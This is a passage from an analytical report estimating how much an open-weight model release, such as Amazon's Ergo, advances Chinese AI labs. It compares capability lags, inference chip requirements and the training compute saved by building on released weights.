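The 5% rule accounts for most of the discrepancy. It favors the open-weight model, since a model that loses to an older rival in 94% of runs still counts as having caught up. Epoch AI reports that the average lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher. The trend probably accounts for the remaining month. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier gained 11.7 points in eight and a half months, or about 16.5 a year. At that pace, 8 points take just under six months. For the first five months of 2026, six months is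 therefore the better central estimate, and four is closer to a lower bound.

### Public tests, private tests and effort

Developers can train on public benchmarks, either deliberately or because the training data happens to include the questions. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 Pro was about as good as models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. Epoch AI accepts that its figure probably understates the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

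The private results, by contrast, have biases that can exaggerate closed models' lead. *How far behind are open models* acknowledges that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and that these companies' faulty set-ups can lower the scores. It also notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material and that the restricted ARC problems have passed through companies' servers, both of which could inflate closed models' scores. Private tests still deserve more weight than public ones, but the upper end of eight to ten months may be too high.

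Scores also depend on how hard the tester works to get the best from a model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A foreign military with good engineers would make a similar effort for its own tasks, so a quick test with default settings can underestimate what that military would get from either model.

Analysts disagree about whether the gap is closing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest around DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on the benchmarks of its time. They find that in each era, open models matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. Both findings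 can be true, because labs can copy a new method faster than before while the leaders move further ahead with it. Cloutier and colleagues also describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a breakthrough and other labs then work out how it did so. An average lag will therefore understate the lead of an American model released just after a breakthrough and overstate the lead of one released late in the cycle.

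### Objections to CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three of CAISI's nine benchmarks account for most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's deficit, and they criticize each one. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, and estimated the rest statistically. Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the other six.

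The six closer results are weaker evidence of parity than they seem. Three are mathematics tests on which both models scored at least 96%, leaving almost no room for a difference. The complaint about ARC-AGI-2 explains little of V4 Pro's deficit on that test. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* pointed out that the test's organisers gave GPT-5.5 85% where CAISI gave it 79%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about 69% where CAISI gave it 63%. CAISI therefore scored the American models about six points lower than the organisers did, but V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. Because PortBench is secret, outsiders can't check whether its tasks are representative, though the secrecy also keeps developers from training on them. The estimated hacking score is a real weakness in the comparison.

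Brand and Lambert's more serious objection is that CAISI tests models in a bare set-up, with a command line and a fixed limit on text, while programmers use them through elaborate software such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to work in. CAISI overstates the gap if open-weight models lose more performance than closed ones in the bare set-up, and understates it if they lose less. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models' lead is larger.

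V4 Pro also matches GPT-5 on the ECI, so eight months is a reasonable estimate for V4 Pro. It was a poor estimate for China as a whole, because Moonshot already had a model that scored higher on the ECI.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

These lags count only publicly available models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company gave it to selected organisations on 7 April. Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, was released to the public on 9 June. The date when the American frontier reached this level therefore varies by up to three and a half months, depending on whether one counts access by staff, selected organisations or the public.

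Chinese labs also have models before they publish them. Raschka's 95 days run to 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, as Axios reported. Counting to the announcement on 16 July gives 84 days. Unreleased Chinese models matter more than unreleased American ones in estimating a release's value to China, because anyone can test the released model, but an analyst can easily underestimate what the rival already has.

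### Comparing the release with the rival's best

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the United States and China, because the open group includes Amazon's Ergo and the closed group includes some of Alibaba's best models. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.6 on the ECI, while the best open-weight model scored 151.0. Treating the open-weight model as China's best would have understated China's level by about two months of progress at the usual rate.

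The relevant comparison is between the released model and the rival's best model on the same index. The gap between the two countries' best models overstates the released model's lead if the American company releases something weaker than its country's best. On 3 December, Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Raschka put Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro because closed American models had reached 323 on 9 June and 337 on 1 September.

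Those three months come from the American calendar and do not show when a Chinese lab passed Ergo's level. Kimi K3 had not passed it in July, since its score matched that of a closed model from April. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it by 4 November, 27 days before Amazon released Ergo. The duration of advantage in general capability is therefore zero on either calendar.

Date matching shows how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. If the released model is ahead of the rival's best, the duration formula instead needs a forecast of when the rival will reach the released model's level, which can take much longer than the lag found by date matching. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 (90% interval: 7 November to 22 February), eight and a half months after that model's limited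 launch. A trend line through China's best models gave 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch.

Moonshot seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner than forecast. On 4 November its Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 is the successor to a model about as good as Mythos Preview. If the ECI gives the same result, Moonshot reached that level seven weeks before the central forecast and three days before the start of the forecast interval. The ECI result may differ, since Kimi K3 had looked weaker on it than on Artificial Analysis's indices. Either way, a forecast from trend lines needs a margin of several months.

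An overall score can also hide an advantage at one kind of work. In its launch announcement for Ergo, Amazon (2026) published results for both models on nine public benchmarks and three private ones of its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro won eight of the nine public tests, and Ergo won all three private ones. A selection:

| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 |
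| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public, science) | 21.3 | 35.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 |

Moonshot may have tuned its model more closely to the public tests, which would fit the research on private benchmarks. But Amazon drew its private tasks from its own businesses, and a company is likely to build a model that is good at the work it does. Ergo was also faster on AI SWE, taking 14.3 minutes a task against 21.7. These results raise the question of how valuable Ergo is for routine software engineering but don't settle it, because Amazon made both the model and the test. Both sets of weights are public, so an independent laboratory could compare the models on the kind of work that a Chinese ministry or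 arms manufacturer would give them.

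## Whether the rival has the chips to run it

A Chinese ministry could download Amazon's Ergo in an afternoon. To use it, the ministry also needs chips with enough memory to hold the model and enough computing power to process each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes. Serving a few hundred users takes little of either, but serving a whole economy takes so much that China's shortage of chips matters most there.

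### Fitting the model into memory

TechPowerUp's *Amazon Announces Ergo, a 1.1 Trillion Parameter Open Model*, a reprint of Amazon's press release, reports that Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the network consists of parallel parts called experts. TrustList's *Ergo* lists 256 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. The next token may use a different eight, so the chips have to hold all the experts.

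At one byte per parameter, the model would take up about 1.1 terabytes, but the actual 8-bit download is 1.17 terabytes, partly because it also stores scaling factors. Amazon also offers a 16-bit version of 2.22 terabytes and a 4-bit version of 626 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 8-bit version needs nine chips and the 4-bit version needs five, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 20 H200s at 8 bits.

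Even desktop machines may be enough for a small team. The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026) describes Ergo running on eight small Nvidia computers with 128 gigabytes each. The site is a weak source, but the claim is plausible for the 4-bit version, which, unlike the 8-bit version, would fit easily in their combined memory.

### Counting the computation

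For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Ergo therefore needs about 2 × 55 billion, or 1.1 × 10^11, operations per token. The number of chips follows from the workload:

chips = (users × tokens per user per day × operations per token) / (86,400 × useful operations per chip per second)

If 100,000 analysts each use a million tokens a day, together they need 10^11 tokens, or 1.1 × 10^22 operations. If each chip manages 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 30% of the H200's advertised 16-bit peak, it performs about 2.6 × 10^19 in the 86,400 seconds of a day, so the analysts need about 420 chips.

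### Why real serving takes more chips

That figure assumes that the chips calculate at the same rate all day, but in practice they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips read all the active parameters from memory for each token. At 8 bits each, Ergo's active parameters take up 55 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so the reading takes about 11 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 0.4. No single H200 can hold Ergo, but the proportions are the same when several share the work. Chips serving one user would be waiting for memory about 97% of the time.

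Operators reduce the waiting by processing many requests together, so the chips read each parameter once for several tokens. On these figures, an expert needs about 31 tokens at once to keep the chips busy. Since each token goes to only eight of the 256 experts, the server needs about 1,000 requests in progress. A large agency can supply that many at busy times, but a small team can't. Amazon has also tackled the problem with hardware. According to TechPowerUp, Ergo generates over 400 tokens a second on Amazon's own chips, and 2,200 when a second chip with very fast memory does part of the work.

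Each request in progress also needs memory for intermediate results, and the amount grows with the length of the text. Agents increase this memory use because they carry growing conversation histories from one step to the next (NVIDIA, 2026). Long histories reduce the number of requests the chips can handle at once and add computation that the simple formula omits. Chips that share a model also lose time passing data to each other.

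If the analysts do all their work in eight hours, the agency needs three times as many chips, or about 1,270. On an isolated network, it can't lend them to anyone else at night. If the chips also run at only half the assumed rate, it needs about 2,500.

Caching reduces the load because the server can reuse its earlier results when an agent sends the same history again. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1 Flash model. The cache held 97.2% of the input, and each chip could read about 26,000 new tokens a second, or about 930,000 including cached ones. An assessor using a token total from a company's bills or announcements therefore needs to check how many of the tokens were new. The figure of 420 chips is based on a million new tokens per analyst per day, which is heavy use.

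### Who runs short

The same calculation produces very different results for different users. The numbers of users in the table below are invented. Its last column halves the chips' rate and assumes that people work eight hours a day and agents run continuously. An agent that writes continuously at 138 tokens a second, the speed DeepSeek reports for a single user of V4.1 Flash, produces about 12 million tokens a day.

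| Use of Ergo | New tokens a day | Chips at the ideal rate | Chips with these allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 analysts, a million tokens each | 20 million | under 1 | 9, to hold the model |
| 100,000 analysts, a million tokens each | 100 billion | 420 | 2,500 |
| A million research agents, 12 million tokens each | 12 trillion | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million workers, a million tokens each | 100 trillion | 420,000 | 2.5 million |

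An intelligence service can probably get 2,500 chips even in a country that is short of them, because the government can give it priority. Money is unlikely to stop it either. At Amazon's prices of $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, the analysts' work would cost between $100,000 and $300,000 a day. A hundred thousand chips for research agents would be much harder to get, since the labs would have to take them from training or from paying customers. A chip shortage therefore limits use across an economy, or by large fleets of research agents, far more than use by an intelligence service.

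Some Chinese developers use the shortage of chips to argue that releases are safe. A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of Chinese models changes little because most people lack the computing power to deploy them at a scale that would threaten China's security. The engineer added that the United States, the one actor with enough computing power, already has stronger models. The argument is sound for threats that need mass deployment, but much weaker for military and intelligence uses that need only a few servers.

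### China's supply of chips for inference

Almost no Nvidia chips reach China legally, so it depends increasingly on its own. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. They don't specify which chips he was comparing. At that ratio, running the 100,000 analysts would take about 10,000 Huawei chips instead of 2,500 from Nvidia, which is still a small project for a large state.

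China's supply of AI chips is tight. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reported that the chip had sold out there by late August and that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In September, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, said Huawei could not meet domestic demand and was limiting its exports. Eric Xu, a Huawei chief, claimed that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Even if true, this doesn't show that China has enough chips, because Nvidia is largely shut out of the market.

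The evidence that Chinese chips can run recent models well is stronger. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software behind its services, on 20 October with support for both companies' chips. On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that this system already carries large-scale user traffic. The performance figures are DeepSeek's own, but other engineers with the same chips can now check them by running the code.

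Huawei also appears to be closing the gap per chip, judging by DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek calculated that an Ascend 950 earns about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. In October it had calculated $38 for a graphics chip, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If both calculations used the same model and prices, the Huawei chip did nearly half as much work as the graphics chip, considerably more than the founder's ratio of one to four implies. That ratio may also have referred to an older Huawei chip.

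ServerNews also reported DeepSeek's claim that one of its clusters handles 155 trillion tokens a day. If 97.2% of those came from the cache, as on the Huawei machines, about 4.3 trillion were new, and the analysts' 100 billion new tokens would be a little over 2% of that. Ergo would probably need a larger share, since DeepSeek's Flash models are its lighter ones, but the comparison again suggests that a single Chinese company could spare enough capacity for an intelligence service.

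Ergo may not run as well on Huawei chips as V4.1 Flash does. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), noted that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. The newly published version of DeepInfer supports V4.1 Flash, so engineers would have to adapt it for Ergo or use other software. Huawei's engineers have good reason to do this, since The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the company's goal as making Ascend run every AI model. Public weights let them start on the day of a release. An estimate should allow some time for this work before counting Ergo as usable in China, particularly for users who can't get Nvidia chips.

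### Moonshot's shortage in July 2026

Moonshot is the clearest public example of a lab with a strong model but too few chips to serve it. On 19 July, three days after launching Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, as quoted in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Moonshot said that requests over the previous 48 hours had greatly exceeded its forecasts, according to the Chinese version of its statement, quoted in full in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026). It reserved its capacity for current subscribers, promised to reopen places in batches, and planned to sell its coding service separately to match demand to computing power more closely.

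The pause is good evidence that chips limit mass use. It is weaker evidence about China's total chip supply, since any company can underestimate demand for a new product, and Moonshot is a start-up with far fewer resources than Alibaba or the state. The pause also didn't keep people from using K3 elsewhere for long, because companies with spare chips could offer the model once Moonshot published the weights eight days later. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who argued that opening a model unlocks computing capacity that others have built.

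### What would mislead an assessor

Training uses thousands of chips together on a single job, whereas separate servers can each run a copy of a finished model for different users. Counting only chips suitable for training therefore leaves out older chips and small sites that could be useful for inference.

Assessors can also overstate the hardware a rival needs by considering only the full-size model. The 4-bit version of Ergo takes up little more than half the memory of the 8-bit version, and the chips have less data to read for each token. Two days after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers renting out Ergo, several of which offered it in 4-bit form. Compression can reduce a model's accuracy, so assessors should test the version the rival would run. For simple tasks, the rival may not need a model this large. Chu reports that SenseTime's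 small SenseNova Loop-9B ran on chips from more than ten Chinese makers from launch day.

According to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), Chinese AI companies have also relied for two years on smuggled Nvidia chips and on Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and in November the US government moved to block both. Smuggled chips are hard to count accurately, so an estimate needs a range for them. Rented chips are easier to trace but suit fewer users. A start-up can use a server in another country, but an intelligence service would have to trust the data centre's owner with its queries.

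A release gives the rival no additional chips. Any chips that a Chinese company uses for Ergo would otherwise be running another model, probably Kimi, so the company gains only the difference in how much work the two models can do on the same chips. Amazon reports that its own coding tasks cost an average of $1.41 each with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If those costs were proportional to the computing each model used, a Chinese company could complete about 12% more tasks with Ergo on the same hardware. The costs are a rough guide at best, because they also depend on what each seller charges and neither was measured on a Huawei chip.

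## What the rival's labs gain by training on top of the weights

A release can also spare a rival's labs some of the computing they would otherwise need for training. A lab can copy the released model's design, fine-tune the model, continue its pretraining, or use it to produce training data for another model. The savings range from a little design work to an entire pretraining run.

### Four ways to build on a release

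A lab that copies the architecture takes the layout of the network, such as the number and type of its layers, and trains its own weights from random starting values. This saves design work and failed experiments, and the new model runs on software others wrote for the original, but the lab must still do all the pretraining. The design may also contain little that is new. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the architecture had changed little since the first Llama and credits the gains mainly to better data and larger-scale training.

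Fine-tuning the model on a fairly small set of examples saves a lab the most work, because it can skip pretraining and perhaps much of the post-training. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's gaps in knowledge, and the lab's engineers get no practice at pretraining.

In continued pretraining, the lab trains the model on a large new body of text before post-training it. This suits a lab that wants a model trained on much more Chinese, code or technical literature than the developer used. The lab keeps the benefit of the original computation but has to prepare the new data itself. For Llama, Meta's researchers removed duplicates at three levels, filtered pages with several kinds of classifier, and trained small models to find the best mixture. They settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. They also had to keep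 up to 16,000 chips working on one job, and in the period they logged, faulty chips interrupted it 148 times. A lab that downloads Llama gets neither the data nor the software Meta used to prepare it and manage the chips.

Finally, a lab can have the released model write examples, grade answers or sort web pages, and then train its own model on the results. Meta's researchers had Llama 2 judge whether web pages met their quality requirements, then trained a faster classifier on those judgements to filter the data for Llama 3. Any lab with Llama 2's weights could have done the same. Llama 3.1 was the first release whose licence allowed developers to use Llama's outputs to improve other models, as Willison noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1*. That permission may matter to a Chinese company with customers abroad.

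A lab can also distil from a closed service, but with the weights it can compute the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token. A closed service usually shows only the chosen text or a few of the probabilities. A student model can learn faster from the full set, but the lab still has to pay to pretrain the student.

### The computation in a release

The embodied compute of a model is the computation its developer spent on training it. The usual estimate is

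operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations are needed to run the model, and the other four or so are used to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters that are active for each token, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after pretraining its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations, which matches Meta's own figure. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip). DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, five months after Llama 3.1 and reported a much smaller total in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

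| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours | 30.8 million (Nvidia H100) | 2.8 million (Nvidia H800) |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $62 million | $5.6 million |

The $2 rate is DeepSeek's assumption about rental prices. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek and Meta both got about 1.2 × 10^18 operations out of each GPU-hour, so DeepSeek saved money by doing about an eleventh as much computation per token as Meta.

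DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost $5.6 million, which some people thought was too low. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of this kind, so the reported hours are plausible for the final run. As DeepSeek itself pointed out, they leave out earlier research and trial runs. A newcomer would therefore have to spend far more than $5.6 million to get to the same point.

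V3 was about as good as Llama 3.1 405B. The developers reported scores of 88.5% for V3 and 88.6% for Llama on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a harder version of the test, they reported 75.9% for V3 and 73.3% for Llama. The test conditions may have differed a little.

Embodied compute is a poor measure of a release's value to a strong lab. DeepSeek could train a model of Llama's quality in 2.8 million GPU-hours, so using Llama instead would have saved it at most that much, about 9% of the 30.8 million Meta used. An analyst who assumed that Llama had saved DeepSeek all of Meta's computation would have put the saving at nearly 21 months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The most it could have saved was the time DeepSeek took to train V3 on that cluster, which was under two months.

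Even two months is an overestimate. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so any further training takes about 11 times as much computation per token as with V3. Continuing Llama's pretraining for another 1.4 trillion tokens would have taken slightly more computation than pretraining V3 from scratch. DeepSeek would then have had a model that needed much more computation to serve, a serious drawback for a company short of chips.

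Meta's figure is a better guide to what the release saved a lab without DeepSeek's methods. To train an equal model, such a lab would have needed closer to the amount of computation Meta used, and it probably would not have trained one. This held only until December 2024, when the lab could download V3 instead.

### Llama in China, 2023 and 2024

Weaker labs were common in China when Llama first appeared. The newsletter article *Five Real Problems of China's Large Language Model Industry* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reports that Chinese companies released more than 130 large language models in 2023. It sorts them into original models, repackaged foreign models and models assembled from several smaller ones, and says the original models were the fewest. In November 2023 Jia Yangqing, a former vice president of Alibaba, wrote that a major Chinese company's model was Llama with a few variable names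 changed.

Premier Li Qiang heard this concern in March 2024, when he visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. A presentation there warned of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most domestic models were built on Llama (Jiang, 2024, *China said to fall short of matching US advances in AI*).

This is good evidence that Chinese companies used Llama widely, but we can learn little from it about how far Llama advanced China's best labs. In a count of models, a renamed chatbot counts as much as a leading lab's main model. "Built on Llama" can mean either that a company trained further on Meta's weights, which saves much computation, or that it copied the architecture, which saves almost none. The institute develops models itself, so it may also have had an interest in stressing the problem to the premier.

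The confusion between weights and architecture was central to a dispute over Yi-34B, a model from Kai-Fu Lee's Beijing start-up 01.AI. In November 2023 a user of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, asked the company to rename two of the model's components so that Yi would work with software written for Llama 2. Critics took this as a sign that 01.AI had repackaged Meta's model. On 21 February 2024 the New York Times reported that some of Yi's technology came from Llama and that 01.AI had built on it by training the system with new data.

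EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the request on Hugging Face. The names of components are only labels, and developers often change them to make models compatible. EleutherAI also argued that Yi and Llama 2 looked alike because nearly all language models do. Meta had invented none of the main changes that separate Llama 2 from the original 2017 design. Google researchers had introduced two of them, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, had introduced a third, which lets the model track the relative positions of words.

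According to EleutherAI, language models differ mainly in their training data, and Meta had disclosed almost nothing about Llama's. Meta also had not released the software it used to train Llama. 01.AI had to build its own data pipeline, with particular attention to Chinese, and its own pretraining system. Geopolitechs reported that the company said it had trained Yi-34B from scratch and had adopted an open architecture to start quickly and run comparisons.

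EleutherAI has the stronger case. The request concerned names and layout, and neither would show that 01.AI started from Meta's weights. If 01.AI did not start from those weights, Llama saved it no pretraining computation. But EleutherAI goes too far when it says that releasing Llama 2's weights did not make it easier for other teams to develop a competitor. By 01.AI's own account, an existing open model gave it a quick start, and a new team benefits from having a working model to compare against. This probably saved some weeks of engineering, though nobody has published an estimate.

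### What remained after Llama

China's leading labs soon stopped depending on Llama, according to Stanford HAI. It did not try to measure the dependence, but its usage figures fit the claim. By September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and 63% of the new adapted models there were built on Chinese models. These figures cover developers worldwide, but they show that a Chinese lab looking for a base model no longer needed an American one.

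Some of the benefit may have outlasted the labs' dependence on Llama. Engineers who worked with Llama in 2023 learned to fine-tune, test and serve large models, and kept those skills when they moved to Qwen or DeepSeek. They could have learned much of this on other open models, but Llama had become the standard that other developers' software supported. This gain is hard to measure because the same engineers were learning from published papers, previous jobs and their own failed experiments too.

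DeepSeek still used Llama in January 2025. Along with R1, it released smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, some built on Qwen 2.5 and others on Llama 3, which it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. DeepSeek didn't have to pretrain these small models itself, and its users got models that were cheaper to run. But the reasoning ability came from R1, which shares V3's size and design, so the smaller models are weak evidence that Llama advanced DeepSeek's best work.

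By 2026, some people in Chinese AI were describing DeepSeek as the common base. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3 and Z.ai built GLM-5 on V3.2. One source said that months of experiments could still produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The newsletter makes clear that these claims are unverified and gives evidence against them. According to Nvidia's description of K2.5, Moonshot started from its own Kimi K2 base and continued its pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens. K2.5 also has 1.04 trillion parameters to V3's 671 billion, so Moonshot could hardly have started from V3's weights without extensive rebuilding, though it may well have borrowed from the design.

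If the claims are even partly true, they affect the estimate in two ways. China has a domestic supplier of base models, so an American release has to beat DeepSeek's latest to be worth building on. But if an American company published a clearly better base model, several Chinese labs could switch to it at once, because they already train on top of another lab's weights.

### An American company on a Chinese base

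The clearest figures on what a base model saves come from Cursor, an American company that makes programming software. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users found references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, replied in a post quoted by Dataconomy that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training.

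The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Cursor Research Team continued K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code. The team then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in software environments that closely imitated real sessions with Cursor's product. It had to supply the code, tasks, environments, training software and Nvidia B300 chips.

Robinson's figure of one quarter is an upper limit on what this release saved Cursor. Cursor chose K2.5 after comparing base models on its own tests, which included how well each model predicted Cursor's code. If Moonshot had not released K2.5, Cursor could have used its second choice and perhaps trained it a little longer.

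Cursor used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5 in May. This time 85% of the computation was its own, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the base supplied the other 15%, Cursor's own training grew from three times the base's computation to nearly six times. The base saved Cursor the same amount of computation both times, although its share of the total fell. A lab with few chips might get 95% of a model's computation from the base, but only because it could add so little of its own.

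Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computation. Kimi's base would have supplied about 1.5% of that. Starting from Kimi still let Cursor sell a strong model while it prepared to train its own. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the plan as releasing a useful model quickly and then specialising it around the way users worked. A Chinese lab could likewise use an American base to release a product earlier and gain more experience of post-training, even if it made no use of that base in its next generation.

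### Turning savings into months

To convert saved computation into time, an analyst can start with the rate at which the lab trains:

cluster time saved = (compute to reach the same level without the release − compute to adapt the released model) / compute available per month

The first quantity is the lowest cost at which the lab could have reached that level itself, perhaps by improving an open model it already has. It equals the developer's own cost only if the lab would have had to do everything the developer did. The second quantity includes any extra cost of working with an inefficient design, such as Llama's.

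Suppose a lab can perform 9 × 10^24 training operations a month, about what 10,000 H100s would deliver at the rate Meta achieved. Training its own base model to match a newly released one would take 2.7 × 10^25 operations, or three months. Adapting the released model would take 4.5 × 10^24, or half a month, so the release saves the lab two and a half months of cluster time.

The lab's next product may not arrive two and a half months sooner, because post-training can't start until the lab also has tasks, examples and grading systems for it. If other staff prepare these while the cluster is busy, the time saved depends on whether the preparation or the cluster's work finishes last.

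| Post-training materials ready | Post-training starts without the release | Post-training starts with the release | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| already | after 3 months | after 0.5 months | 2.5 months |
| after 2 months | after 3 months | after 2 months | 1 month |
| after 4 months | after 4 months | after 4 months | none |

Some Chinese labs may be waiting for training data. AI Proem's sources claimed that data companies sell expensive training examples to a leading American lab with one or two months of exclusivity, then sell part of the same material cheaply to Chinese labs. If a lab is waiting for that data, a free base model does not help it release its product sooner.

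Such a lab still has two and a half months of free cluster time, which it can use to start pretraining its next model. That benefit shrinks as the lab's cluster grows. The release saved the lab 2.25 × 10^25 operations, which would take only half a month if its cluster were five times as large by the next run.

A lab also saves less time if a comparable open base model is coming soon. If one is due in six weeks, the lab can wait and adapt that instead, so the earlier release brings its product forward by at most six weeks. A lab that already has a better base saves no time, so Amazon's Ergo doesn't speed up most Chinese labs unless they need its strength at long coding tasks.

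Building on another lab's weights can also slow a lab down later. A lab that skips pretraining loses the chance to practise it, and may be unprepared if the next base model arrives late or not at all. Cursor avoided this by starting its own pretraining within months, but it had a partner with an enormous supply of chips, and few Chinese labs have such a partner.

### Why nobody has measured the effect of one release

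No study has isolated how much time a single release saved China's labs. Every lab could download Llama at about the same time, so there is no similar group of labs that had to work without it. Comparing labs that used Llama with labs that did not would be misleading, because weaker labs had more reason to build on it, and this could make Llama seem to have held its users back. ChatGPT's success, a surge of investment, American chip controls and other open models also affected these labs during the same two years.

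Researchers often can't tell which base model a developer used. Cursor disclosed its base model only after users had found it. Chinese companies have had an incentive to conceal theirs, and Geopolitechs describes developers who altered repackaged models to make them seem original. A list of acknowledged descendants therefore misses some labs that trained on Llama's weights, and a list of models with a similar architecture includes some that didn't.

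A lab could measure part of the effect by giving the same further training to the released base and to the best alternative it has. In a related experiment, Cursor continued the pretraining of a small Qwen model for three different lengths of time, then gave each version identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning, so a better base can still be an advantage after a lot of further training.

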